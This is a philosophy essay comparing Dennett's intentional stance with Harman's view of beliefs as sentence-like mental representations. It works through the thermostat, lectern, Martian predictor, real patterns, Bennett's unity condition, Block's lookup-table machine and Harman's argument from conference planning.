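# Are beliefs stored sentences or attributions? Dennett's intentional stance and Harman's mentalese compared

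## What the disagreement is about

Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will usually open the fridge when she wants milk, tell a guest where to find it, and show surprise if the shelf is empty. Saying that she believes this is a belief attribution, a statement that a person, animal or machine believes some proposition. People mostly agree about such statements, but philosophers disagree about what makes them true. On one account, she has the belief because her brain contains a state that stands for milk being in the fridge, with parts arranged rather like the words of a sentence, and this state helps cause what she does. On a rival account, she has the belief because attributing it to her is the best way to make sense of and predict her behavior.

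In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) used the milk example to introduce two views of belief. According to realism, as Dennett described it, having a belief is like having a virus. An observer can often make a very good guess from the symptoms, but the guess is about something inside the patient, and looking inside would settle it. Similarly, if we knew enough about the woman's brain, we could tell whether she believed there was milk in the fridge even if she kept silent or lied. According to interpretationism, the best interpretation of a creature's behaviour and circumstances fixes what it believes. On this view, having a belief is like having style or talent. When people are asked whether a man has style, they tend to say it depends on what you are interested in, and nobody would scan him to find out.

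Each comparison suits some cases better than others. The virus picture seems to suit the belief that there is milk in the fridge. Dennett's harder case is a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett thought it would take a bit of a story to make anyone accept that the man really believed rabbits are birds. People are similarly sceptical when beliefs are attributed to infants, animals, computers and robots. Dennett added that no serious theorist holds either picture in so bald a form, and he wanted to keep something from both. Belief, he wrote, is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour.

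### Some terms

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case, whether or not she is thinking about it. This is broader than ordinary English usage, in which "I believe so" often signals doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes among its examples the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state of taking some stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Gilbert Harman's *Is There Mental Representation?* (1978) uses the example of Paul's being in Pittsburgh. A person may believe that Paul is there, want him to be there, hope that he is or fear that he is, and these are different attitudes towards the same state of affairs.

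Attitudes such as beliefs are about things. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and the word has no special connection with intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. It helps to separate the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what the vehicle represents. Suppose a robot stores a line of machine code that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". The vehicle is the pattern of charges in its memory, and the content is that water is H2O. A second robot could store the same content in quite different hardware.

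Functionalism is the doctrine that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with an admittedly simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity played this role in humans and something made of silicon played it in Martians, both would be in pain. Functionalism therefore allows that animals and machines may have beliefs. It is not enough to settle the choice between the virus and style pictures, because a functionalist can still ask whether each belief has its own inner state that plays its role.

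Beliefs can be explicit or implicit. A belief is explicit, in Harman's sense, if it is itself a state with causes and effects, whether or not it is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then recalls it while watching a video and tells a daughter. If a lasting state of Kai caused the remark, and that state was the belief, then Kai believed it explicitly throughout. An implicit belief is one that we can truly attribute although no separate state corresponds to it. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, but hardly anyone has considered the question, and it is implausible that the answer was already stored in their heads.

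### From Ryle to Fodor

The dispute grew out of the decline of behaviourism. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that much of what we say about minds concerns dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. On the simplest version of this idea, "Amelia is thirsty" means that she will drink water if someone offers it. Critics replied that a belief leads to no particular behaviour by itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism, Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. It seems we cannot say what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning his other beliefs and his desires, which the behaviourist hoped to explain.

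W. V. Quine raised a separate difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate a wholly unfamiliar language using only what its speakers say and do. Quine argued that conflicting translations could fit all of this evidence equally well, and that no further fact would make one of them right. Philosophers call this indeterminacy. If what people's sentences mean is indeterminate, what they believe may well be indeterminate too, since we report most beliefs in sentences.

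Meanwhile, computers made inner states respectable again. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a suitably programmed computer could answer an interrogator well enough to pass for a human. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam compared mental states to the states in a machine's program, where each state determines, for a given input, what the machine will do and which state it will enter next. This comparison accounts for Gene, because it treats believing that it will rain as a state that leads to taking an umbrella only when combined with another state, wanting to stay dry. An engineer can also describe such states without relying on introspection.

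Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) went further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued that the only "remotely plausible" theories of cognition treated it as computation, and that computation needs a medium of representation with the structure of a language. He concluded that psychologists were provisionally committed to such a medium in the head. The language of thought hypothesis says that thinking operates on inner representations with parts and structure like those of sentences, in a language usually called mentalese. On this hypothesis, someone who believes that whales are mammals has a mental word for whales and a mental word for mammals, combined in a mental sentence. William of Ockham had worked out the idea in detail around 1323, but it had dropped out of sight by the seventeenth century.

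### Dennett and Harman

*Language, Mind, and Knowledge* (Gunderson 1975), published in the same year as Fodor's book, contains papers by both philosophers compared in the following sections. Dennett (1942–2024) studied under Ryle and taught for most of his career at Tufts University. In his Oxford thesis (Dennett 1965), he examined the ordinary senses of words such as "aware" and "intend", and offered theoretical replacements where he found the words vague or inconsistent. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (Dennett 1975), his paper for Gunderson's volume, he discussed the idea that a brain might hold its owner's beliefs in something like writing.

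Harman (1938–2021) taught at Princeton and had set out his account of the mind in *Thought* (1973). *Language, thought, and communication* (Harman, 1975), published in Gunderson's volume, compares two accounts of what happens when people talk. According to the "decoding" account, a listener translates English into some other inner code and understands the result. According to the "incorporation" account, which Harman preferred, a person who learns English adds it to the system of representation she thinks with, so she has nothing to translate. Harman's mentalese therefore includes the thinker's own natural language, unlike Fodor's, which is innate and common to the whole species. Fodor held that a child could not learn English without already having mentalese.

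### Three separate questions

Defenders of stored beliefs sometimes say that a believer has a determinate representation of what she believes. This phrase conflates three claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

One disagreement is about whether belief requires an inner representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what is in his head. A philosopher who thinks belief is a matter of actual and possible behaviour will count him as a believer whatever a brain scan might show. A representationalist, who holds that central cases of belief require an inner representation with the same content as the belief, will take his behaviour as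 good evidence of such a representation, but not as the belief itself.

Inner vehicles, if there are any, need not be built like sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system of representation resembles a language if it makes compound representations out of simpler ones and if the content of a compound depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down to water with little oxygen, which is safe for them. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted the magnets as a system that represents the direction of safe water, though he denied that the bacteria have full beliefs. Nothing in this system resembles a noun or a verb. One can even imagine a creature whose inner states for "P" and "P and Q" have no part in common. Its state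 for "P and Q" would represent something complex without being made of simpler representations.

Fodor argued that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Mental sentences with movable parts would explain why these abilities come together, but so would mental maps, since a map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. Maps would also explain how changing one belief seems to change many others without effort, since moving a mountain on a map alters its distance from everything else on the map. Maps are less suited to vague or contradictory beliefs. A sentence can state that there are some lakes east of the mountain without specifying how many, but it is hard to draw an unspecified number of lakes on a map. Harman claimed only that some mental representation is in language. He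 thought that much of it, perhaps most, is not, and may be more like pictures, maps or diagrams.

The remaining question is whether a vehicle has exactly one content. An inscription in an undeciphered script may clearly consist of words and still have two plausible readings, and Quine's argument suggests that in some cases there might be no fact about which reading is correct. A similar problem can arise inside a head for causal theories of meaning, which explain what a representation means by what regularly causes it. Suppose horses normally cause a certain mental word, but on dark evenings a cow sometimes causes it too. The word could then mean "horse" or "horse or cow". Fodor answered that it means "horse", because cows would not trigger it unless horses did, while horses would trigger it even if cows never had. Whether or not he was right, we could not settle the question just by finding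 the word in the brain. Conversely, a creature's behaviour might allow only one good interpretation even if nothing in its brain resembled a sentence.

### The two views in brief

Dennett held that a believer is simply an intentional system, something whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. We take this stance when we treat the system as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The system believes a proposition when the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief, and how well an interpretation predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

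Harman held that common sense is our best present account of thought, and that it treats some beliefs as inner representations that are structured like sentences and that cause further beliefs and action. He also held that the natural language a person speaks becomes part of the system she thinks in.

Dennett and Harman were fairly close on whether inner representations exist. Dennett expected some version of the language of thought hypothesis to prove correct, provided that its defenders allowed enough latitude, and Harman admitted doubts about whether explicit mental representation exists at all. They disagreed about whether belief depends on inner representation or the reverse. For Dennett, an inner feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system, so an investigator first finds that the intentional stance works and then looks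 for the representations. On Harman's best account, explicit representations come first, and a person believes something implicitly only if it follows fairly obviously from what she represents explicitly. If surgeons opened Rudolfo's head and found an intricate mechanism with no separate state for any of his opinions, Dennett would still call him a believer in the fullest sense. Harman would have to conclude either that Rudolfo has no opinions about football or that the best present account of belief is wrong.

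## How the intentional stance treats a thermostat and a lectern

Dennett would call Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, a believer whatever surgeons found in his head. Because this test depends so little on what is inside the head, it might seem to count almost anything as a believer. In *True Believers*, Dennett did count the thermostat, which he said turns off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, but he wanted to exclude the lectern in the room where he was speaking. His reason depends on how the intentional stance works and what other methods of prediction it competes with.

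### Physics, design and belief

One way to predict what an object will do is to find out what it is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. Dennett called this the physical stance. A cook takes it when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The physical stance always works in principle, but for most complicated objects nobody could do the calculation.

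From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. The prediction may fail if the clock is broken or extremely cold, and then we have to use physics to predict what it will do. The design stance also works for many things that no engineer built, such as hearts and kidneys.

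The intentional stance ignores the design as well. Someone playing against a chess computer rarely knows how its program works. She supposes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects a sensible move. She can seldom predict the exact move this way, but she can narrow the options. Dennett guessed that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. This method takes less effort but is riskier, because her prediction now fails if the program plays badly as well as if the machine breaks down.

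Dennett compared the intentional stance with astrology, another strategy for predicting what people will do. If astrology worked on some people, we could call them astrological systems, and we would want to know why it worked. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people. But the intentional stance works on people nearly all the time. Dennett added that it also works on most mammals, on birds, fish and spiders, and even on clams, since a clam that "believes" there is danger will keep its shell shut until something convinces it that the danger has passed.

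### What to attribute

Once a predictor decides to treat a system as a rational agent, she works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true. "Ought" here refers to what a rational agent in that position would believe and want, not to a moral obligation.

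Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. If a man with good eyesight was in the room and awake while someone loaded a gun, we tend to dismiss his claim that he didn't know it was loaded. Because the rule covers only relevant truths, we don't suppose that the same man knows the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, which he could easily have worked out but had no reason to care about. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget even important things.

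It also leaves out false beliefs. Dennett required a special story about where a false belief came from, and that story will consist mostly of true beliefs. Suppose a man falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool. He believes this because he correctly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. Or suppose he believes something false because Jones told him, and he is right that Jones said it, is clever, and meant no deceit. The man who telephoned to ask whether rabbits are birds is puzzling because it is hard to think of such a story for him.

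It follows that believers mostly believe truths. Dennett doubted that anyone could count beliefs, but he thought that at least nine in ten of a person's beliefs would fall under his rule. Even Democritus, whose physics was, let us suppose, entirely false, had countless humdrum true beliefs, Dennett replied, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. The reply is easier to make because Dennett used "opinion" for a more sophisticated state, roughly that of betting on the truth of a particular sentence. Much of what we would ordinarily call Democritus's beliefs about physics would be opinions, and Dennett admitted that this makes it almost trivial to claim that most beliefs are true.

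We attribute desires in a similar way, starting with obvious ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adding desires for whatever the system believes will help it get these things. Language makes much more specific desires possible. We could hardly attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a creature that couldn't ask for them. Language can also make a desire seem more exact than it was. Dennett imagined a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. He thought people do something similar with beliefs, putting vague convictions into precise words because conversation requires it. Dennett thought that believing a particular sentence to be true was a special case, and perhaps a poor guide to other beliefs, though concentrating on the words can make it seem obvious that beliefs are like sentences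 stored in the head.

The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate as the evidence requires. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, but the system only needs to draw those that bear on what it is about to do. Dennett set aside the harder problem of people who contradict or deceive themselves, for whom the stance may yield no clear answer.

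### The lectern

These rules seem to fit the lectern rather well. We can attribute to it the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there above all else. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If one correct prediction were enough to make something an intentional system, both the lectern and every rock would qualify.

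Dennett answered that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we picked a belief and a desire to fit. We could just as well have said that it believes the floor is dangerous and is too frightened to move, since nothing it does would support one explanation over the other.

The intentional stance works a little better on the thermostat than on the lectern. Someone who has never seen the thermostat's wiring can assume that it wants the room at 20 degrees and can tell how warm the room is. She can then predict that opening a window in January will start the boiler, that lighting a fire will stop it, and even that holding a cup of hot tea next to the sensor will give the thermostat the false belief that the room is warm. These predictions vary with the circumstances, and any of them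 could have been wrong. Dennett therefore allowed that the strategy works on the thermostat, at least a bit. He declined to draw a line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that are merely handy to treat as if they did, because he thought the task would either never end or end with someone drawing the line by decree.

An engineer who understands the wiring can make the same predictions without mentioning beliefs. If the lectern doesn't count as a believer because we can predict it in other ways, perhaps the thermostat is a believer for the householder but not for the engineer. Dennett found that conclusion intolerable, and he admitted that he had sometimes described his view in ways that suggested it. He wrote that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they took it is a perfectly objective fact.

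The philosopher Mark Richard later argued that Dennett had not solved the problem of the lectern. Dennett's reply in *Get Real* (1994) put more weight on the number of successful predictions. A single success counts for almost nothing, especially when the prediction is that an object will do nothing. People impress us because we can make up any number of new predictions about them on the spot by asking what it would be rational for them to do, and most of these predictions do far better than chance. This explains the lectern's failure without referring to what an engineer happens to know. It also suggests that the thermostat only just passes, since there are few interesting questions to ask about what it will do next.

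### Giving the thermostat eyes and ears

The thermostat's beliefs are also thin in that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Dennett granted it about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But an engineer could attach the same mechanism to a float and a valve to control the water in a tank, or to other devices to control the speed of a train. From the mechanism alone, we can say at most that it "believes" that something is too F or too G, and that if it wants the thing to be more F, it should do K. Its belief is about this room's boiler only because someone has connected the mechanism to that boiler.

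Dennett then imagined giving the device an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also gave it some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping.

Each addition rules out some interpretations. The original mechanism could have been about temperature, water or speed. A device that also responds to shivering people and to facts about Winnipeg makes little sense as a controller for a water tank, because neither has any bearing on how full the tank is. Once it also buys fuel and checks for draughts, it is hard to think of any job it could be doing except keeping people warm. Dennett compared this with breaking a code, where a long message is much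 less likely than a short one to have several possible solutions. With enough additions, only one interpretation will be workable in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

The additions also limit what the inside of the device can be like. A general-purpose eye, unlike a simple detector of shivering objects, needs complicated machinery behind it. The state we call the belief that the room is cold previously did nothing but start the boiler. Now it must be able to arise from a sight, a remark or an inference about the time of year, and it must contribute to decisions about fuel and draughts. If the device is moved to a different environment, it will detect the change and adjust its state to suit. Dennett therefore claimed that his apparently shallow test of belief severely constrains what is inside a believer. Only a system with a great deal of inner organisation could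 behave in ways we can predict extensively from the intentional stance.

Dennett called this organisation representation. On his view, the growing thermostat doesn't start to represent the world at any particular moment. The simple thermostat has a minimally demanding representation of the world, a household robot has a more demanding one, and people are at the far end of the same scale. But it doesn't follow that the representations are like sentences, since mental maps might serve the device as well.

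### The Martians and the stockbroker

The philosopher Robert Nozick put the problem about the engineer in a stronger form. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict everything we do, particle by particle. They could treat us as an engineer treats a thermostat, and work out Wall Street's closing prices days in advance without supposing that anyone believed or wanted anything. It might seem to follow that we have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures who can't predict us this way.

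Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real regularity in the world they are observing. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He could have dialled with the other hand or used different words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A great many different movements, by many different people, would all have counted as ordering 500 shares, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common. Dennett compared them to someone who doesn't realise that quite different devices could screw into an engine and serve as spark plugs.

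Dennett then imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She tells her husband it's nice that he's coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to him.

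Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the human, so he must already think of at least one human as having beliefs. Dennett took this to show that no intelligent creature that communicates and makes predictions can avoid taking the intentional stance towards itself. A member of his audience in Oxford also objected that if the Martian's calculations covered the human, the Martian would have foreseen the human's prediction and would not be surprised by it. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information about the traffic had produced a true sentence about the car.

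One might also object that the Martians could list every possible sequence of movements that counts as ordering 500 shares, which would give them a purely physical description that was just as good for prediction. In *Get Real*, Dennett accepted that such a list exists, although it would be unimaginably long. He said that we could also list, in terms of subatomic particles, everything that counts as a herbivore, and nobody thinks this makes herbivores unreal. The list would contain all the cases but wouldn't explain what they had in common.

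This seems to me the right answer to Nozick, but it establishes less than it may appear to.

The intentional stance shows that there is an objective pattern in what people do, which we describe by mentioning beliefs. Someone who thinks beliefs are sentences in the brain can accept this and add that the sentences cause the pattern. Dennett thought the first claim was beyond serious doubt but the second still needed evidence.

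### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say more exactly what he meant by a real pattern. He starts with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, so the picture shows five black squares. A program then changed some of the dots at random. In the cleanest picture, one dot in a hundred is wrong, and the squares are easy to see. In the worst, half the dots are wrong, and no trace of the squares is left.

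Suppose we want to send someone one of these pictures. We can always send the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett called this list the bit map. But we may be able to use fewer bits by sending the rule about black and white squares and a list of the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Building on this definition, Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

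We can estimate this for the six pictures. Suppose it takes 50 bits to state the rule and the number of exceptions. Locating one wrong dot among 900 takes about ten bits. The cleanest picture has nine wrong dots, so it takes about 50 + 90 = 140 bits, far fewer than the 900 in the bit map. With 90 wrong dots, the list of exceptions alone takes 900 bits, so it would be better to send the bit map. A more efficient method is to number all the possible ways of choosing 90 dots out of 900 and send only the number of the one that occurred. This takes about 420 bits, or 470 with the rule included.

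| Dots changed | Rule and list of exceptions | Rule and numbered set of exceptions | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 bits | 120 bits | 900 bits |
| 10% | 950 bits | 470 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% | 2,300 bits | 775 bits | 900 bits |
| 33% | 3,020 bits | 870 bits | 900 bits |
| 50% | 4,550 bits | 945 bits | 900 bits |

The pattern fades gradually and disappears somewhere between the last two rows. The middle rows also show why Dennett added that nobody needs to have thought of the shorter description. Someone who knew only the first method would find no saving in a picture with 10 per cent noise, but the saving would still exist. Ordinary image files behave similarly. Geometry Matters reproduces six 65-kilobyte checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse, which compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes as the noise increases.

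John Haugeland, who had written about intentionality with Dennett, saw a tension in how Dennett described patterns, sometimes as things an observer could recognise and sometimes as things that exist regardless of observers. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that the definition of randomness reconciles the two. Any series that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could pick up, even if no actual one does. In the same essay he regretted having once let Ned Block call him an instrumentalist, because people use that word for those who regard even electrons as useful fictions.

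Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to beliefs. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules are the grid's entire physics. Yet some groups of cells, called gliders, appear to travel across the grid, and others appear to eat the gliders. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer that plays chess out of such pieces, on a grid of about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew this could predict the grid's future, with some risk of error, by working out a good chess move instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

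Dennett also used his pictures to explain why a neat pattern in behaviour need not come from an equally neat one in the brain. The program that made the first six pictures started with perfect squares and added noise. Fodor thought of belief this way, as clean mental sentences obscured by various accidents. But Dennett made another set by the opposite method. He scattered black dots more thickly in some places than others, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp black bars gradually appeared, though nothing in the process had specified their edges. He suggested that words might similarly sharpen our thoughts, making a much messier process in the brain look as definite as a list of sentences.

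The bit-map test is useful, but it doesn't explain why the lectern fails. "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a record of the lectern's position at every moment of the day, and "it stays where it is" is shorter still and doesn't mention wants. To exclude the lectern, we have to compare the intentional description with the best alternative as well as with the raw data. But this comparison may also exclude the thermostat, since "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is a very good alternative.

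Computer scientists later turned a comparison of this kind into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) described an artificial reasoner that observes a system's behaviour and estimates how probable it is that the system is an agent, which plans its actions to reach a goal, or a device, their term for anything else. In simple experiments, the method classified some behaviours as those of devices and others as those of agents, and a system that occasionally changed its goal could still count as an agent. The result still depends partly on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can apply each sort of explanation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small simulated grids, and tries a related approach in more complex environments. *Formalising the intentional stance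 2* (2025) questions whether anyone could separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still asks mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to use in measuring an AI system.

### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett, who agreed with Dennett about most things, thought the thermostat should be excluded and that there was a principled way to do it.

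Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He called this the unity condition.

A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we learn nothing more by adding that the creature wants food and thinks waving will provide it. Another animal might dig, stalk, or wait beside a burrow, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these occasions, but on each one the animal can do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. Because we can't describe this pattern without mentioning food-getting, Bennett thought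 we were entitled to say that the animal wants food and has beliefs about how to find it.

To allow for animals' mistakes, Bennett required only that the animal's surroundings resemble, as far as it can tell, surroundings that offer food, and that its behaviour would probably have worked in surroundings that do. He used the same method to decide which belief or desire to attribute. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry. It may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If it also calls when they could use the information in some other way, that is some evidence that it wants them to have the belief.

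The thermostat fails the condition. It has one kind of input, the temperature at its sensor, and one kind of output, a switch that opens or closes. Bennett accepted that things can meet the condition to different degrees, but he pointed out that some things can still fail to meet it at all. Dennett had written that only a complex system could be an intentional system "of any interest", and Bennett wanted him to write that only a complex system could be a genuine one.

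Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that his own rules already imposed the discipline Bennett wanted and were "not mild at all". He also doubted that the condition could separate genuine intentional systems from the rest, because what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another may call an inflated name for a list of simple reflexes. Some engineers are brilliant and others only repeat the solutions they know, but Dennett saw no degree of flexibility at which real understanding begins. A perfectly rational system, like a frictionless bearing, is an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

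The remark about reflexes fits poorly with what Dennett said elsewhere. When the Martians offered a long list of physical movements in place of "ordering 500 shares", he answered that a list doesn't explain what its members have in common. Bennett could say the same about food-seeking. The important question is probably whether the list is complete. The sea creature's list has one entry, and we have no reason to expect more. If an animal that digs and stalks meets a new kind of obstacle, we expect it to find a new way around, and we can use the idea that it wants food to work out roughly what to look for. Dennett agreed with Bennett that we need some reason to expect new entries on the list, such as evidence that the animal can learn.

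Bennett's condition therefore seems a good account of when attributing beliefs becomes worthwhile, and it fits Dennett's story about the thermostat. The device begins to satisfy the condition once it can learn that it is cold from a sight, a remark or the date, and can respond by buying fuel or blocking a draught. Bennett thinks that the ordinary thermostat on the wall has no beliefs, and Dennett thinks that it has a few very poor ones, but they would make the same predictions about it.

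### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's objection concerns the other end of the scale, where behaviour is very rich. He imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a giant table, which contains a suitable response to anything its partner might say at any point. The machine does no reasoning. Since we could predict its replies by treating it as a well-informed and rational speaker, it seems that Dennett must call it a believer, though most people feel that it has no mind.

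In *Get Real*, Dennett first answered that philosophers shouldn't take such a machine seriously. Even with only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, a conversation in which the other speaker had ten turns could go in 10³⁰ different ways, and the machine's table would need an entry for each. Dennett compared Block's machine to a shark born to a cow. Biologists don't worry about whether such an animal would really be a shark, and physicists don't worry about what to call something that attracts iron but lacks the internal structure of a magnet. Finding one would give them more urgent problems, because so much of their physics depends on the two going together.

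This answer limits Dennett's theory to systems in our world. In *True Believers* he said that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer, which sounds like a claim about any system we can describe. In *Get Real* he claimed only that nothing in our world will behave like a believer without a suitable structure inside. He agreed with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust or jelly could not have beliefs, and said that meeting a plausible believer without inner structure would refute his whole theory of mind. But he didn't think every inner difference mattered. If Tweedledum and Tweedledee recognise faces by quite different methods but never differ in what they can recognise, Dennett would attribute the same beliefs to both.

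His second answer was that looking things up can be a sign of intelligence. A sensible navigator goes to sea with the difficult astronomy already worked out and written in a book. If we discovered that Oscar Wilde had lain awake most nights composing and memorising witty replies to remarks somebody might make, we might admire him a little less, but the jokes would still be his. Dennett concluded that if a machine ever conversed by looking up its replies in a giant table, someone intelligent must have filled in the table.

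That seems right about the work, but it doesn't show that the machine is a believer. Wilde both thought of the jokes and told them, whereas the machine only delivers replies that somebody else composed. Dennett conceded that we might be left wondering who the intelligent agent was. If it was whoever wrote the table, we could predict the machine's conversation extensively from the intentional stance even though the beliefs belonged to someone else. Dennett can avoid this result by insisting that no such machine will ever exist, but then his account of belief depends on what it is possible to build.

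Block's machine is also a problem for the view that storing sentences is enough for belief. It contains more sentences than any library, and each of them causes its own appearance on the screen. But no entry combines with another to produce a third. If the table contains "the shop shuts at five" and "it is now six", the machine can't derive from them that the shop is shut. It can display that conclusion only if someone has already written it down too. On Harman's account, a representation gets its content from the part it plays in perception, inference and action, and the entries in the table play almost no part in these.

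## Harman's argument from planning a conference

In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman discusses an everyday case in which a belief and a desire combine to produce a new desire, whereas the entries in Block's lookup table never combine to produce a new entry. Ned wants Paul to be in Pittsburgh and believes that Paul will be there if Ned holds a conference in the city on mechonetics, an imaginary subject. So Ned comes to want to hold the conference.

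This explanation would satisfy most people who asked why Ned was booking a lecture hall. Harman thought that anyone who accepts it also assumes something about the structure of Ned's beliefs.

### What the explanation assumes

The explanation relies on the commonsense principle that if someone wants P, and believes that P will be the case if Q is, he may come to want Q. Here P is Paul's being in Pittsburgh and Q is Ned's holding the conference. The principle uses "may" rather than "will" because Ned might hate organising conferences or know an easier way to attract Paul.

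The same principle covers a cook who wants the soup to be warm, believes that it will be warm if she lights the stove, and so wants to light the stove. In each case, P is the whole of what the person wants and part of what the person believes. Q is the other part of the belief and the whole of the new desire. If Ned's belief had no parts, nothing in it would match his desire. We would then need a separate law for every pair of a belief and a desire that produces a new desire.

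The order of the parts matters too. Suppose Ned believed instead that he would hold a conference if Paul were in Pittsburgh, perhaps because Paul always talks him into it. This belief has the same two parts, but it gives Ned no reason to want a conference, even if he wants Paul in Pittsburgh. Something in Ned's belief must therefore mark which part is the condition, as "if" does in a sentence. Harman credited the philosopher Israel Scheffler with observing that commonsense principles of this kind presuppose logical structure in mental states.

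Beliefs also seem to have smaller parts. The belief that Paul is in Pittsburgh must share one element with the belief that Paul is in Boston, and another with the belief that Mary is in Pittsburgh. Harman compared the first element to a name and the second to a predicate. He concluded that there must be mental names, mental predicates, mental connectives such as "if", and mental quantifiers corresponding to "all" and "some". Ned would need a quantifier if he had inferred his belief about Paul from the belief that everyone who works on mechonetics goes to every conference on it.

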